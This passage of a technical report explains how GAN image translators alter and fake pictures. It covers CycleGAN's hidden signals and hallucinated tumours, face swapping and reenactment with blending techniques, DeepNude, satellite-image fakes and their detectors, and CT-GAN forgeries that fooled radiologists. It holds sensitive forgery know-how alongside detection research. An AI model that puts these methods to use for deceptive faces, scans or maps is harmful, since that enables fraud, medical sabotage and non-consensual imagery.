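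They measured hidden information by replacing every colour in a generated map with the nearest colour from the map's legend, which removes faint variations. The "honesty gap" below is the resulting increase in the restored picture's error. Noise sensitivity is how much the restored picture changes when noise is added to the map. The first dataset pairs frames from the video game Grand Theft Auto V with label maps, and the second is the aerial photographs and street maps.

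| Dataset | Version | Accuracy of the map | Honesty gap | Noise sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game frames | CycleGAN | 0.226 | 27.4 | 447 |
| Game frames | With noise | 0.240 | 9.2 | 94 |
| Game frames | With guess discriminator | 0.237 | 11.4 | 213 |
| Aerial photographs | CycleGAN | 0.233 | 21.8 | 251 |
| Aerial photographs | With noise | 0.242 | 12.3 | 222 |
| Aerial photographs | With guess discriminator | 0.241 | 7.5 | 235 |

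Both remedies considerably reduced the hidden information, but on aerial photographs they barely changed the sensitivity to noise. The maps became only slightly more accurate. Pix2pix, trained on matched pairs, scored 0.404 on the game frames and 0.301 on the aerial photographs, so the hidden signal explains little of CycleGAN's disadvantage. The comparison is also imperfect, because Bashkirova and colleagues gave the cycle-consistency loss a lower weight in most of the modified versions.

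*Focus on Content not Noise* (2023) describes a filter inside the cycle that removes the hidden signal by removing fine detail from the translated pictures. In tests on two sets of microscope images, the filter improved the training of software that outlines cell nuclei.

### Invented and erased tumours

A faint signal can also let CycleGAN make a large visible error without raising its losses. If G removes an object from a picture but encodes it in faint variations, F can put the object back, and the cycle-consistency loss stays low. Removing the object can also lower G's adversarial loss.

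Suppose that half of the input scans show a tumour, but only 20% of the scans in the target collection do. If G translates every scan faithfully, half of its outputs show tumours. The formula for the optimal discriminator then gives a perfect translation of a tumour scan a score of 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5), or 0.29, and that of a healthy scan 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5), or 0.62. G can raise its average score by erasing tumours. If tumours were more common in the target collection than in the inputs, G could raise its score by adding them.

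Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, tested this by translating synthetic brain scans from one type of MRI image, FLAIR, into another, T1. Half of CycleGAN's input scans showed tumours, and the researchers varied the share of target scans with tumours from 0% to 100% across eleven levels. At each level they trained a CycleGAN, a conditional GAN like pix2pix and a network with only an L1 loss, making 33 models. They then used a separate classifier, which was about 80% accurate, to check translations of 300 new scans for tumours.

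As the share of tumour scans in the target collection rose, the classifier labelled a larger share of CycleGAN's outputs as tumours. CycleGAN erased tumours when that collection contained only healthy scans, and added them to healthy brains when it contained only tumour scans. The classifier's labels for the conditional GAN's outputs were more stable, though that network's pixel errors still changed with the mix. The L1 network was the least biased and failed mainly on tumour scans when it had trained on none. The adversarial loss that makes pictures sharp therefore made them less faithful. Cohen and colleagues advised against using translated scans for diagnosis without a way to check them.

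Paired training reduces the problem because the discriminator can compare each output with its input. The review *Data synthesis and adversarial networks* (2021) also describes pix2pix as more stable than CycleGAN on such scans, but says it probably still invented some features. The review suggests adding a loss on regions that experts have marked, such as tumours, to make the generator preserve them.

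In *StegoGAN*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) used the hidden signal to prevent invented content. During training, a small extra network marks the features of each target picture that have no counterpart in the source collection. The system passes these features separately to the generator that restores the picture, and adds noise to the translated picture to block a faint code. It also gives that generator these features when translating a source picture, so the result can pass the discriminator without the generator inventing any. After training, the generator works without them.

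Wu and colleagues trained CycleGAN and StegoGAN on healthy source scans and a set of target scans in which 60% showed tumours. On healthy test scans, CycleGAN produced 21.9 false tumour pixels per 10,000, and StegoGAN produced 1.1. In a similar test with street maps, StegoGAN added no false highways at any proportion of highways they tried, while the other methods added more as highways became more common in the training maps. StegoGAN needs careful tuning because the developer must decide how readily it treats a feature as having no counterpart.

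These errors all occur because the adversarial loss rewards output that is typical of the target collection, whether or not it is true of the input. A summer street translated into winter may gain a snowdrift or lose a café table because the winter photographs usually look that way. The result can look entirely like a real photograph and still misrepresent the street. Deliberate tampering with scans doesn't depend on such errors, since the forger chooses what to add or remove.

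### Whether the hidden signal helps detection

A detector could in principle look for the hidden signal, since Chu and colleagues found fine variations in generated maps that were missing from a real one. The signal might also occur in photographs. Bashkirova and colleagues found signs of it when they translated pictures of one computer-generated person into pictures of another, even though every picture had one correct match and G did not need a hidden signal.

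But JPEG compression, which is used for most photographs online, was enough to stop F from decoding the signal. Compression may still leave statistical traces for a detector to find, because a detector only has to identify something unusual, whereas F has to recover the original photograph.

No published study seems to have shown that detectors use this signal, and some evidence suggests they can work without it. Zhang, Karaman and Chang (2019), in *Detecting and Simulating Artifacts in GAN Fake Images (Extended Version)*, trained detectors on imitation fakes, made by passing real photographs through a generator with CycleGAN's design that learned only to reproduce its input. There was no second generator and no cycle-consistency loss, so the training did not reward hiding a signal. A detector trained on the spectra of real and imitation horse pictures correctly classified an average of 94.0%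 of pictures across 14 categories of real images and CycleGAN fakes. The average varied with the training category and was 72.4% when the detector was trained on winter landscapes.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the detectable pattern to upsampling, which every CycleGAN generator performs regardless of its loss function. They did not test whether the hidden signal makes detection easier. A study could test this by training the same generator with and without noise in the cycle and comparing how often a detector catches each version's images.

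## How faces are edited, swapped and animated

CycleGAN learns one edit and its reverse at a time. A face editor with black, blond, brown and grey hair would need twelve CycleGAN generators, one for each colour change in each direction, and each would learn from only two of the four groups of photographs. In general, k groups need k(k − 1) generators.

### StarGAN: one generator for many edits

*StarGAN* (Choi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) used a single generator that receives a photograph and a label for the desired result. For celebrity portraits, the label was a list of five numbers, each 0 or 1, for black hair, blond hair, brown hair, male and young. The software copies each number across a grid the size of the picture and stacks the five grids with the picture's red, green and blue ones, so the first layer receives eight grids. To give a young woman blond hair, the user sets "blond" and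 "young" to 1 and the rest to 0.

The discriminator has two outputs. One scores patches for realism, as in pix2pix, and the other estimates which labels fit the picture. If c is the requested label and c′ the photograph's original label, the generator minimises

L_G = −E[D(G(x, c))] + E[−log D_cls(c | G(x, c))] + 10 · E[‖x − G(G(x, c), c′)‖₁].

The first term is the adversarial loss, in the Wasserstein form with a gradient penalty. The second, with a weight of 1, is a classification loss that is low when the discriminator assigns the requested labels to the edited picture. The discriminator learns to classify from real photographs only, so the generator's mistakes do not affect how it recognizes attributes such as blond hair.

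The third term is CycleGAN's cycle-consistency loss, with the same weight of 10, but a single generator both edits the picture and reconstructs the original, using the original label for the reconstruction. That label specifies brown hair but not the exact shade, so the loss still encourages the generator to hide such details in the edited picture.

Choi and colleagues shrank the CelebA portraits to 128 by 128 pixels and set 2,000 aside for testing. They trained on the remaining 200,000 or so for about a day on one graphics card. They showed crowd workers an original portrait with four edited versions and asked them to choose the best one based on realism, quality of the change and preservation of the person's identity. Of the three competing systems, CycleGAN and DIAT needed a separate network for each change, while IcGAN compressed the face to a short code and generated a new face from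 it.

| Edit | StarGAN | CycleGAN | DIAT | IcGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair colour | 66.2% | 20.0% | 9.3% | 4.5% |
| Sex | 39.1% | 16.6% | 31.4% | 12.9% |
| Age | 70.6% | 13.3% | 6.9% | 9.2% |
| All three together | 52.2% | 11.9% | 15.6% | 20.3% |

The workers compared the fakes only with one another. To combine edits, CycleGAN and DIAT had to process the picture several times in a row, while StarGAN made all the changes at once.

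Choi and colleagues think StarGAN also benefited from training on all the groups of photographs together. Their second test, on facial expressions, had only about 500 photographs for each of eight expressions. CycleGAN could train on only two expressions at a time, or about 1,000 photographs, while StarGAN could train on all 4,000. A separate classifier misclassified 2.1% of StarGAN's expressions, 6.0% of CycleGAN's and 0.45% of real ones. The workers' votes are better evidence than these error rates, because the GANimorph experiments showed that edits can mislead a classifier without visibly changing the picture.

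The researchers also trained one StarGAN on both collections, although the celebrity portraits had no expression labels and the expression photographs had no labels for hair colour. They filled in the missing labels with zeros and added a marker to indicate which collection's labels to use. When they set the marker wrongly on purpose, StarGAN ignored the requested expression and made the person look older, because it treated the zero filled in for "young" as meaning old.

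### StarGAN v2: many results for one edit

The original StarGAN gives one result for each photograph and label, so a given portrait always gets the same blond hair. De Mitri and colleagues add that it makes only local changes. *StarGAN v2* (Choi, Uh and colleagues, 2019) replaced the label with a style code, a list of 64 numbers. One network makes style codes from random numbers, and another extracts them from a reference photograph. The researchers divided the portraits only into men and women, and the networks learned hairstyles, makeup and beards as styles within each group.

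The style code s enters the generator through adaptive instance normalization, or AdaIN, which changes each value h in a feature map to

γ(s) · (h − μ)/σ + β(s).

This resembles the SPADE formula, but γ and β are the same at every position, so the code sets the picture's style while the layout comes from the photograph. An extra loss requires the style encoder to recover s from the edited picture. This prevents the generator from ignoring the code, a problem pix2pix had with its random noise. Another loss term rewards the generator for producing different pictures from different codes.

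StarGAN v2 lowered FID on 256-pixel celebrity portraits to 13.7, from 98.4 for the original StarGAN. More than half of this drop, from 80.5 to 32.3, came when the system began to produce several outputs per photograph. The researchers attribute this part of the drop to the larger number of samples in the calculation. The rest reflects real improvements, as a new discriminator and better training lowered FID from 98.4 to 80.5, and the style code and variety term lowered it from 32.3 to 13.7. Crowd workers chose StarGAN v2's portraits as the best of four systems in 68.9% of votes. The researchers dropped the PatchGAN design because it had not improved the pictures.

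### Editing inside StyleGAN

StyleGAN makes a face from a list of numbers and, as Choi and colleagues point out, has no input for a photograph. To edit a real portrait, the software first has to find a list w for which StyleGAN's output, G(w), resembles that portrait. This step, called GAN inversion, can use gradient descent on the numbers or a trained encoder. If n is a direction in which faces grow older, the edited portrait is G(w + αn), where α sets the strength of the change.

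StyleGAN re-creates the whole picture from the numbers in w, including the parts the user wanted to keep. A mole, an earring or lettering in the background may change or vanish if w does not encode it. StarGAN also computes every pixel afresh, but like CycleGAN, it works from a large grid of features that retains the photograph's layout.

In the expression test, IcGAN failed to preserve people's identities and produced male faces, which the StarGAN researchers attribute to its low-dimensional code. StyleGAN's approach can freely change the shape of a face or a hairstyle because the generator does not build on the original outlines.

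Researchers still use both approaches to test defences against deepfakes. Baek, Seo and colleagues (2026) compared methods that slightly alter a portrait before publication to spoil later edits. They used StarGAN, StyleCLIP (a text-guided StyleGAN editor) and a diffusion-based system as the attribute editors.

### The original face-swap autoencoder

The 2017 "deepfakes" software has one shared encoder and a separate decoder for each of two people. Suppose someone wants to put Anna's face on Ben in a video. The encoder learns together with both decoders, one of which learns to rebuild pictures of Anna and the other pictures of Ben. The two sets of pictures do not have to match in pose or expression. After training, the software encodes each frame of Ben and sends the code to Anna's decoder, which returns Anna's face with Ben's expression.

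This works because each decoder's weights can store what stays constant about one person, such as the shape of the nose. The short code then has to carry what varies between pictures, such as pose, expression and lighting. Both decoders learn to use codes from the same encoder.

Nothing fully enforces this division, so traces of Ben can remain in the code. *Deep Face Swapping via Cross-Identity Adversarial Training* reports that the swapped faces tend to look like both people. The original training scores only rebuilt faces, because no photograph shows the correct result of a swap. The researchers added discriminators, which can score swapped faces without such a photograph.

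The original software probably did not use conditional GANs, although *FSGAN* (Nirkin, Keller and Hassner, 2019) says it did. *NullSwap* (2025) and Li and colleagues describe the software as a pure autoencoder, and the documentation for *faceswap-GAN*, a 2018 program, says that it adds adversarial and perceptual losses to the original.

According to an earlier version of the *faceswap-GAN* documentation, the adversarial loss made faces sharper, and the perceptual loss, which uses features from the face-recognition network VGGFace, made eye movements more realistic. The plain autoencoder in the comparison would have done much better with longer training, according to the same page, so the example pictures there exaggerate the difference.

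Petrov, Gao and colleagues (2020) made a more careful comparison in *DeepFaceLab*. DeepFaceLab is a widely used face-swapping program whose basic design uses a shared encoder and two decoders. By default, it trains with squared error and a measure of structural similarity, without a discriminator. When the developers added one, wrinkles and moles became sharper, but the swaps did not resemble the source person more closely, and the measured distance from that person's identity stayed at 0.61. The average pose error rose from 1.06 to 1.33, although it varied so much between videos that the rise may mean little.

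The main drawback of this design is that it needs separate training for each pair of people. DeepFaceLab's quick mode took three hours on one consumer graphics card and produced a face only 96 pixels wide.

### Swapping faces without new training

FSGAN can swap two faces it was not trained on. Its first network adjusts the source face to match the target's pose and expression, using a map of 70 facial landmarks such as the corners of the eyes. A second network marks out the face and hair in the target picture, a third fills in parts of the source face that were hidden, and a fourth blends the result into the target.

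Three of these networks follow pix2pixHD, including its discriminators at several scales. Nirkin and colleagues trained the pose-changing network on paired data, using two frames of the same person from a video. They gave the network the first frame with the landmarks of the second, and used the second frame as the correct answer. They weighted the perceptual loss at 1, the L1 loss at 0.1 and the adversarial loss at 0.001.

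FSGAN turns the head in several small steps when the source and target poses differ greatly, but too many steps blur the skin. On 500 test videos, its average pose error was 2.5 degrees, compared with 4.1 for the original deepfakes software. Both systems scored 0.38 on matching the source person's identity, where lower is better. FSGAN processed about ten frames a second on a data-centre graphics card.

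SimSwap instead represents the source person by an identity code. *Facke* (2022), a survey of face swapping, explains that a pretrained face-recognition network turns the source photograph into this code, a list of numbers, and a series of AdaIN layers feeds it into the features of the target picture. The γ and β of the earlier formula come from the identity code. Face-recognition networks learn to give similar codes to different photographs of one person, so the code should contain little about the pose or lighting in the source photograph.

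To train the swap without a correct answer, SimSwap combines several losses. The identity loss is

L_id = 1 − cos(v_result, v_source),

where v is a face's identity code and the cosine is 1 for codes that point in the same direction. A cosine of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.2. When the source and target photographs show the same person, the target itself is the correct answer, and a reconstruction loss compares the two. The adversarial loss uses two discriminators at different scales.

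SimSwap also adapts feature matching from pix2pixHD. It compares the swapped face with the target picture using only the discriminator's last few layers, which describe broad properties, such as expression, that the swap should preserve. *Facke* notes that also comparing the earlier layers would constrain fine texture and could make the face look more like the target person.

According to *SimSwap* (2021), earlier methods either failed on new people or lost attributes such as expression and gaze. Its design became the usual pipeline, and *MotionSwap* (2025) still builds on it by adding attention layers and training for 400,000 steps. *CanonSwap* (2025) criticises AdaIN because it changes the entire feature map, not only the face, and can make training unstable. CanonSwap instead calculates

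F_out = A · F_id + (1 − A) · F_normal,

where F_id contains the new identity, F_normal does not, and the mask A is close to 1 on the face and 0 elsewhere. Other recent systems swap faces with StyleGAN inversion or diffusion models, as *Assessing the Use of Face Swapping Methods as Face Anonymizers in Videos* (2025) recounts.

### Masks and blending

Most face-swapping tools work on a cropped, upright face and must put the result back into the frame. DeepFaceLab detects the face, finds its landmarks, and rotates and scales it to a standard position. After the swap, it reverses the rotation and scaling and uses a mask to select which pixels to replace. The mask must leave out anything in front of the face, such as a hand or glasses. Automatic masks sometimes fail at this, so Petrov and colleagues let users draw a few masks by hand and train a network on them.

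A plain paste usually leaves a visible seam because the generated skin has a different colour from the neck and forehead. DeepFaceLab first adjusts the face's colours to match the frame and then applies Poisson blending, a technique from 2003. It keeps the differences between neighbouring pixels in the generated face but takes the brightness at the edge from the frame. Formally, it finds the picture f that minimises

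‖∇f − ∇g‖²

inside the mask, where g is the generated face and ∇ stands for the differences between neighbours, while f equals the original frame outside the mask.

In the row of pixels below, the mask covers the three in the middle.

| | Left edge | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Right edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated face | 140 | 142 | 150 | 142 | 140 |
| Plain paste | 100 | 142 | 150 | 142 | 108 |
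| Poisson blending | 100 | 104 | 114 | 108 | 108 |

With a plain paste, brightness jumps by 42 levels at the left edge. Poisson blending spreads the mismatch evenly over the row, so the jump shrinks to 4 levels and the bright spot in the middle remains.

FSGAN trains a network to imitate the result of Poisson blending, with an adversarial loss to make the output look more natural. Without this network, the skin colour and lighting of the swapped face did not match the rest of the picture.

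Blending hides the seam of a swapped face, but the pixels inside the mask still come from a generator and the rest from a camera. StarGAN, by contrast, computes every pixel of a portrait, so any pattern that its layers add can extend across the whole picture. The generated pixels in a swap have also been rotated and resized. If a 96-pixel face has to cover 384 pixels of a video frame, the fourfold enlargement leaves the skin smoother than the neck beside it. Most swapped faces also lack small details such as moles and wrinkles, so Petrov and colleagues add a sharpening network. Sharpening makes the face look more detailed, but it does not reproduce the grain that the camera recorded in the surrounding pixels.

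A mask inside the network, like CanonSwap's, limits where the identity changes, but later layers still compute the pixels both inside and outside the masked area.

### Animating a face by translating a rendering

Face2Face, an early reenactment system, used computer graphics to make one person's face follow another's movements. It fitted 3D models to both faces, transferred the expression and warped the skin texture from the original video. Later systems used an image-translation model for the final step.

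*Deep Video Portraits* (Kim, Garrido and colleagues, 2018) starts from a video of the person to be animated. Software fits a 3D face model to every frame, with separate numbers for identity, expression, head pose, eye movement and lighting. It then renders the model as a simple computer-graphics face. Each rendering and its original frame form a training pair, so no labelling is needed. A conditional GAN with a U-Net-style generator learns to turn the renderings into realistic frames.

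To animate the person, the software takes the expression, head pose and eye movement from a video of an actor and keeps the person's own identity and lighting. It renders this combination, and the trained network turns the rendering into a photographic frame. The rendering shows only a face, so the network also has to fill in the hair, body and background.

*State of the Art on Neural Rendering* (2020) says that training typically requires five to ten minutes of video, and that the trained network works for only one person in one setting. This restriction makes the translation easier, because the network needs to learn only one person's hair and one background.

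Neural Textures, introduced in *Deferred Neural Rendering* (2019), improves the input to the translation network. An ordinary texture is a picture wrapped around a 3D model, with three colour values at each point. A neural texture has 16 values at each point, which the system learns together with the network. These values can store information that a colour cannot, such as how a patch of skin looks from different angles. The network can then produce realistic frames even if the 3D model is inaccurate. The version in FaceForensics++, a collection of manipulated videos, was also trained with pix2pix's patch discriminator.

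### Why the frames flicker

A translator that processes each frame separately can make every frame look real and still produce an unconvincing video. Suppose a strand of hair could plausibly have a brightness of 0.3 or 0.5. A tiny change in the rendered face may switch the generator's output from one value to the other. Both values occur in real photographs, so a discriminator that receives one frame at a time should not lower its score for either, but repeated switches make the hair shimmer when the video plays at 25 frames a second.

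Wang, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Video-to-Video Synthesis*, addressed this with vid2vid, which turns sequences of label maps, face sketches or body poses into video. Its generator estimates how each part of the previous frame moves and shifts the pixels accordingly. According to *S-Flow GAN* (2019), a mask then combines the shifted frame with newly generated pixels. If m is the mask, the calculation is

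new frame = (1 − m) · shifted previous frame + m · generated pixels.

When m is near 0, the strand of hair keeps its brightness from the previous frame. The generator has to create new pixels mainly where something comes into view, such as an ear when the head turns. But copying can carry an error from one frame into the next.

vid2vid also has two kinds of discriminator. One scores individual frames, and the other scores short sequences together with their estimated motion. *Temporally coherent video anonymization through GAN inpainting* (2021) explains that the video discriminator receives three frames at a time. It can give a low score to a strand that goes from 0.3 to 0.5 and back to 0.3, since real hair rarely does that.

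The system repeats the test on video with a lower frame rate. If it keeps every third frame, three frames span seven frames of the original, or 0.28 seconds at 25 frames a second. This helps with slower flicker, but the discriminator would still not detect a face changing gradually over ten seconds. Wang and colleagues used these methods to produce street scenes up to 30 seconds long and about 2,000 pixels wide.

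A discriminator for video is not always necessary. *Generative Adversarial Networks for Image and Video Synthesis* (2020) lists three alternatives: penalising differences between a frame and a shifted copy of the previous one, smoothing the inputs before translation, or repairing the finished video. DeepFaceLab can smooth the facial landmarks across neighbouring frames, because small errors in their positions make the swapped face shake.

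Newer systems can animate a single photograph. *LivePortrait* (2024) reports 12.8 milliseconds per frame on a high-end consumer graphics card, fast enough for a live video call. The system still has trouble with large differences in pose, and the picture can jitter when the person in the driving video moves their shoulders a lot.

### DeepNude and its successors

The same tools have made it easy to abuse people with an ordinary photograph of them. DeepNude, an app that turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes, was released for download on 23 June 2019. Its anonymous maker told Motherboard, VICE's technology site, that the software was based on pix2pix and trained on more than 10,000 nude photographs of women (Cole, 2019, *This Horrifying App Undresses a Photo of Any Woman With a Single Click*). The maker also said the idea came from GANs that turned daytime photographs into night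 scenes. No outside examination of the software confirms the maker's account of its training.

Motherboard's journalists found that most of DeepNude's images had visible flaws, but some were passably realistic. The program took about 30 seconds to make an image and needed no technical skill, whereas face-swapped videos had taken hours or days to make. Katelyn Bowden, who founded an organisation against revenge porn, told Motherboard that anyone could now become a victim without ever having taken a nude photograph.

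The developers withdrew the app on 27 June, four days after its release. According to AFP's *'DeepNude' app to 'undress' women shut down after furor* (2019), they said the probability of misuse was too high if 500,000 people used it. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor and president of the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, replied that this reasoning made no sense because the app's intended use was already abusive.

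Such abuse no longer requires a dedicated app, since general image generators can edit a photograph from a written request. Since 2025, people have used the chatbot Grok this way to make sexualised pictures of real people, including minors. Many countries have made sexual deepfakes a crime. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 bans publishing them without consent and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

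### Which methods build on pix2pix and CycleGAN

Only some face deepfakes derive from pix2pix or CycleGAN. Others use a discriminator in a different design, and the earliest face swaps had no discriminator.

| Method | Connection to pix2pix or CycleGAN |
|---|---|
| DeepNude | Built on pix2pix, by its maker's account |
| Deep Video Portraits | Conditional GAN that translates paired pictures, as in pix2pix |
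| vid2vid | Extends paired translation to video |
| FSGAN | Generators and discriminators based on pix2pixHD |
| StarGAN | CycleGAN's generator and cycle loss, with a PatchGAN discriminator |
| StarGAN v2 | CycleGAN's cycle loss, without a PatchGAN |
| Neural Textures | Translation from a rendering, with pix2pix's discriminator in the FaceForensics++ version |
| SimSwap | Mainly the adversarial loss, plus a feature-matching loss adapted from pix2pixHD |
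| StyleGAN editing | Adversarial loss only |
| faceswap-GAN, and DeepFaceLab with its optional discriminator | Adversarial loss only, added to an autoencoder |
| The 2017 deepfakes software, and DeepFaceLab by default | Neither the translators nor an adversarial loss |
| Face2Face | Neither, since it uses computer graphics |

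## How scenes, maps and medical scans are altered

Deepfake research concentrates on faces, but several of the best-known pix2pix and CycleGAN results were images of streets, maps and landscapes. Scenes and some medical images suit image translation better than faces do.

### Why scenes are easier to fake than faces

People know how a face should look, so they can tell something is wrong just from eyes that differ in colour or height. They don't know how many trees an unfamiliar hillside should have or where the trees should stand, so a generator can place them with much more freedom.

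The textures are also easier to fake because grass, gravel and leaves are irregular. A generator has to reproduce their general character, which a patch discriminator checks, but not the position of each blade or stone. Regular images such as street maps are harder to fake, and pix2pix's fake maps fooled fewer people than its fake aerial photographs.

A change of season, weather or time of day mostly alters colour and texture rather than shape. When summer becomes winter, the grass turns white, but the kerbs, roofs and hills keep their outlines. CycleGAN handles such changes well but is poor at changing shapes. Training pictures are also easy to find, from fixed webcams or unmatched summer and winter photographs. The resulting fake can show a place accurately but mislead viewers about the date. For example, someone could add snow to a July photograph of a blocked road to support a claim that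 the road was closed in January.

Some of these changes require more than recolouring the scene. To turn summer into winter, the generator has to invent whatever the leaves hid, such as a wall behind a tree. The winter sun is also lower, so a generator that only recolours the ground leaves shadows that are too short for the season. At night, the light comes from lamps and windows instead of the sky. Few viewers check these details, but an investigator can compare the shadows with the sun's position on the claimed date, or the snow with weather records.

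### Tacoma in the style of Seattle and Beijing

*Deep fake geography?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2019 warning from an official at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency that people were using AI to alter satellite images for malicious purposes. The researchers could not get any such images, so they made their own with CycleGAN. They trained it to turn street maps into satellite images of Seattle or Beijing, then gave it maps of Tacoma, a city near Seattle.

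The University of Washington's *A growing problem of deepfake geography* (2021) reports that researchers chose Seattle because its terrain and land use resemble Tacoma's, and Beijing because its terrain and land use differ from Tacoma's. One Tacoma neighbourhood gained low buildings and greenery in the Seattle version and tall buildings with dark shadows in the Beijing version. Roads and building positions stayed much the same in both. A casual viewer might attribute the odd colours and shadows to poor image quality.

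The public dataset contains 4,032 of these fakes and 4,032 real images from Google Earth, all 256 pixels square. Binghamton University's *Map integrity* reports that Zhao and colleagues compared the two groups on 26 measures and found statistical differences on 20. The fakes were dimmer and less colourful than the real images, with sharper edges and mottled rather than uniform roofs. Chengbin Deng, one of the researchers, cautioned that the differences depended on the cities used to make the fakes.

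The 26 measures cover spatial properties such as edges, the distribution of colours, and spatial frequency (how much broad shape and fine detail an image contains). Zhao and colleagues used them to train a support vector machine, a simple classifier that draws a boundary between two groups. In *Geo-DefakeHop*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) repeated the test and compared the results with those of their own detector. In the table below, precision is the share of images labelled fake that really are fake, and recall is the share of fakes that the detector catches. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

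| Evidence used | Precision | Recall | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial measures | 78.2% | 73.6% | 75.8% |
| Colour measures | 72.9% | 86.2% | 79.0% |
| Frequency measures | 49.1% | 100% | 65.8% |
| All 26 measures | 82.7% | 91.9% | 87.1% |
| Geo-DefakeHop, 3-by-3 filters | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The result for the frequency measures is weaker than it looks because about half of the test images were fake. A detector that labelled every image fake would also have a recall of 100% and a precision of about 50%.

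Fine detail was nevertheless usually the most useful evidence for Geo-DefakeHop, which learns small filters from the images, ranging from broad brightness to the finest detail, and keeps those that best separate real images from fakes. The version in the table uses only one filter and has 827 adjustable parameters. *Evaluation of Pre-Trained CNN Models for Geographic Fake Image Detection* (Fezza, Ouis and colleagues, 2022) reports an F1 score of 99.0% on the same dataset with ResNet-50, which has about 25 million parameters.

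Adding faint random noise to the images, with a standard deviation of 2% of the brightness range, lowered the F1 score of the 26-measure method only to 83% in Chen and colleagues' test but to 52% in Fezza and colleagues' test. Chen and colleagues had also added noise to the training images, while Fezza and colleagues had added it only to the test images. Fezza and colleagues' test is closer to what happens when a detector receives an image that someone has altered in an unexpected way.

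### GDD: newer fakes of the Earth from above

A perfect score on 8,064 images from one generator and three cities is weak evidence that a detector will catch other satellite fakes. In *GDD* (Arndt, Dias and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States trained five detectors on Zhao and colleagues' dataset. The detectors scored between 98% and 100% on other images from that dataset, but only 45% to 64% on the researchers' new dataset, where guessing would give 50%.

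The new dataset, also called GDD, has 18,410 images. The 8,500 real ones come from six collections of satellite and aerial photographs. Eight generators produced 7,500 complete images. Only one of these generators is a GAN, R3GAN, which the researchers trained on satellite images. The other seven, Stable Diffusion 3.5, two versions of Flux2, DiffusionSat, GeoSynth, NeDS and RSPaint, belong to the diffusion family. The remaining 2,410 images contain local changes, such as an object copied from elsewhere or a region that RSPaint filled in.

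After training on GDD, four of the five detectors correctly classified 94% to 99% of new images from the generators and photograph collections used in training. Their accuracy fell to between 85% and 89% with unfamiliar generators, and to between 69% and 82% when the real photographs also came from unfamiliar collections. The fifth, UnivFD, never exceeded 70%. Many errors were false alarms. The detector Co-SPY, for example, labelled 272 of 333 real images from one unfamiliar collection as fake. The hardest real images to classify included cloudy scenes and landscapes without buildings or trees.

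The share of fakes that each detector missed varied greatly between generators.

| Generator | In the training data? | UnivFD | AIDE | Co-SPY | DINOv3-sup | SimLBR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R3GAN | Yes | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| NeDS | Yes | 63% | 1% | 1% | 5% | 19% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | No | 10% | 3% | 0% | 3% | 4% |
| GeoSynth | No | 21% | 12% | 7% | 13% | 12% |
| RSPaint | No | 53% | 48% | 42% | 70% | 49% |

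NeDS simulates a disaster in an existing image, and RSPaint fills in a region of one. Arndt and colleagues found the output of both highly realistic next to real photographs. Images that Stable Diffusion 3.5 generated from text alone were often recognizable as fake because they had mirror symmetry or grids of tiny buildings. A text-to-image model has to generate a plausible arrangement of roads and buildings, which an editing model can take from the real image.

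Arndt and colleagues also tested software that marks altered pixels. They scored it with F1, this time counting pixels. One program, TruFor, averaged 0.62 as released and 0.80 after further training on GDD.

| Local change | TruFor as released | After training on GDD |
|---|---|---|
| RSPaint's region pasted into the original image | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| RSPaint's complete output | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Object copied within the same image | 0.44 | 0.64 |

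The first two rows use the same generator, RSPaint. When the researchers pasted only the changed region into the original image, generated pixels lay next to camera pixels. When they kept the complete output, RSPaint had recomputed the whole image, so no camera pixels remained for contrast and TruFor did much worse. A copied object is also hard to find, probably because its pixels come from the same photograph as everything around it.

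### Adding and removing signs of cancer

A CT scan is a three-dimensional X-ray image that doctors view as a stack of slices. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky and colleagues (2019) tested whether generated tissue could pass as real in lung scans. They used two conditional GANs of the same general type as pix2pix. Each receives a small cube cut from a scan with its centre blanked out. One fills the gap with a growth that looks cancerous, and the other with healthy-looking tissue. A lung scan can contain more than 157 million voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels, and the blank centre covers only about 4,000.

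Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, diagnosed 80 complete scans without knowing that the researchers had altered any of them. A lung-cancer screening program that had won a million-dollar competition in 2017 diagnosed the same scans. The table gives the number of wrong diagnoses.

| Type of scan | Number of scans | Errors by the three radiologists | Errors by the software |
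|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer added | 30 | 89 of 90 | 30 of 30 |
| Cancer removed | 30 | 81 of 90 | 26 of 30 |
| Unaltered, with cancer | 10 | 1 of 30 | 0 of 10 |
| Unaltered, without cancer | 10 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 10 |

The radiologists and the software were almost always right about the unaltered scans, so poor diagnostic skill does not explain the errors. Mirsky and colleagues report overall success rates of 99.2% for adding cancer and 95.8% for removing it. The first figure matches the table, but the second should be 89% by these counts. They also write that the software "was fooled completely", which is true only of the added cancers.

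The radiologists judged that all the added cancers needed follow-up and at least a third needed immediate surgery or a biopsy. The most experienced radiologist rated them as the most dangerous. Only one radiologist reported anything odd, some noise where the network had removed a growth. Mirsky and colleagues suggest that people searching for large growths can overlook other signs, even obvious ones.

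In a second trial, the researchers told the radiologists about the tampering and asked them to find it in 20 scans, five of each type. The tampering's success rate fell to 70% for added cancers but only to 90% for removed ones. One radiologist noticed a pattern that exposed several of the fakes. The warning also led the radiologists to mistake real findings for fakes, and they had little confidence in their answers. The percentages are imprecise with so few scans, but the tampering clearly still fooled radiologists who had been warned about it.

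### Why generated tissue passed and pasted tissue did not

Mirsky and colleagues also tested a simpler forgery, in which software pasted growths from real patients into healthy scans. The radiologist with five years of experience examined ten of these altered scans and ten authentic ones, knowing that some were fake. The radiologist identified all ten forgeries but labelled three authentic scans as fake.

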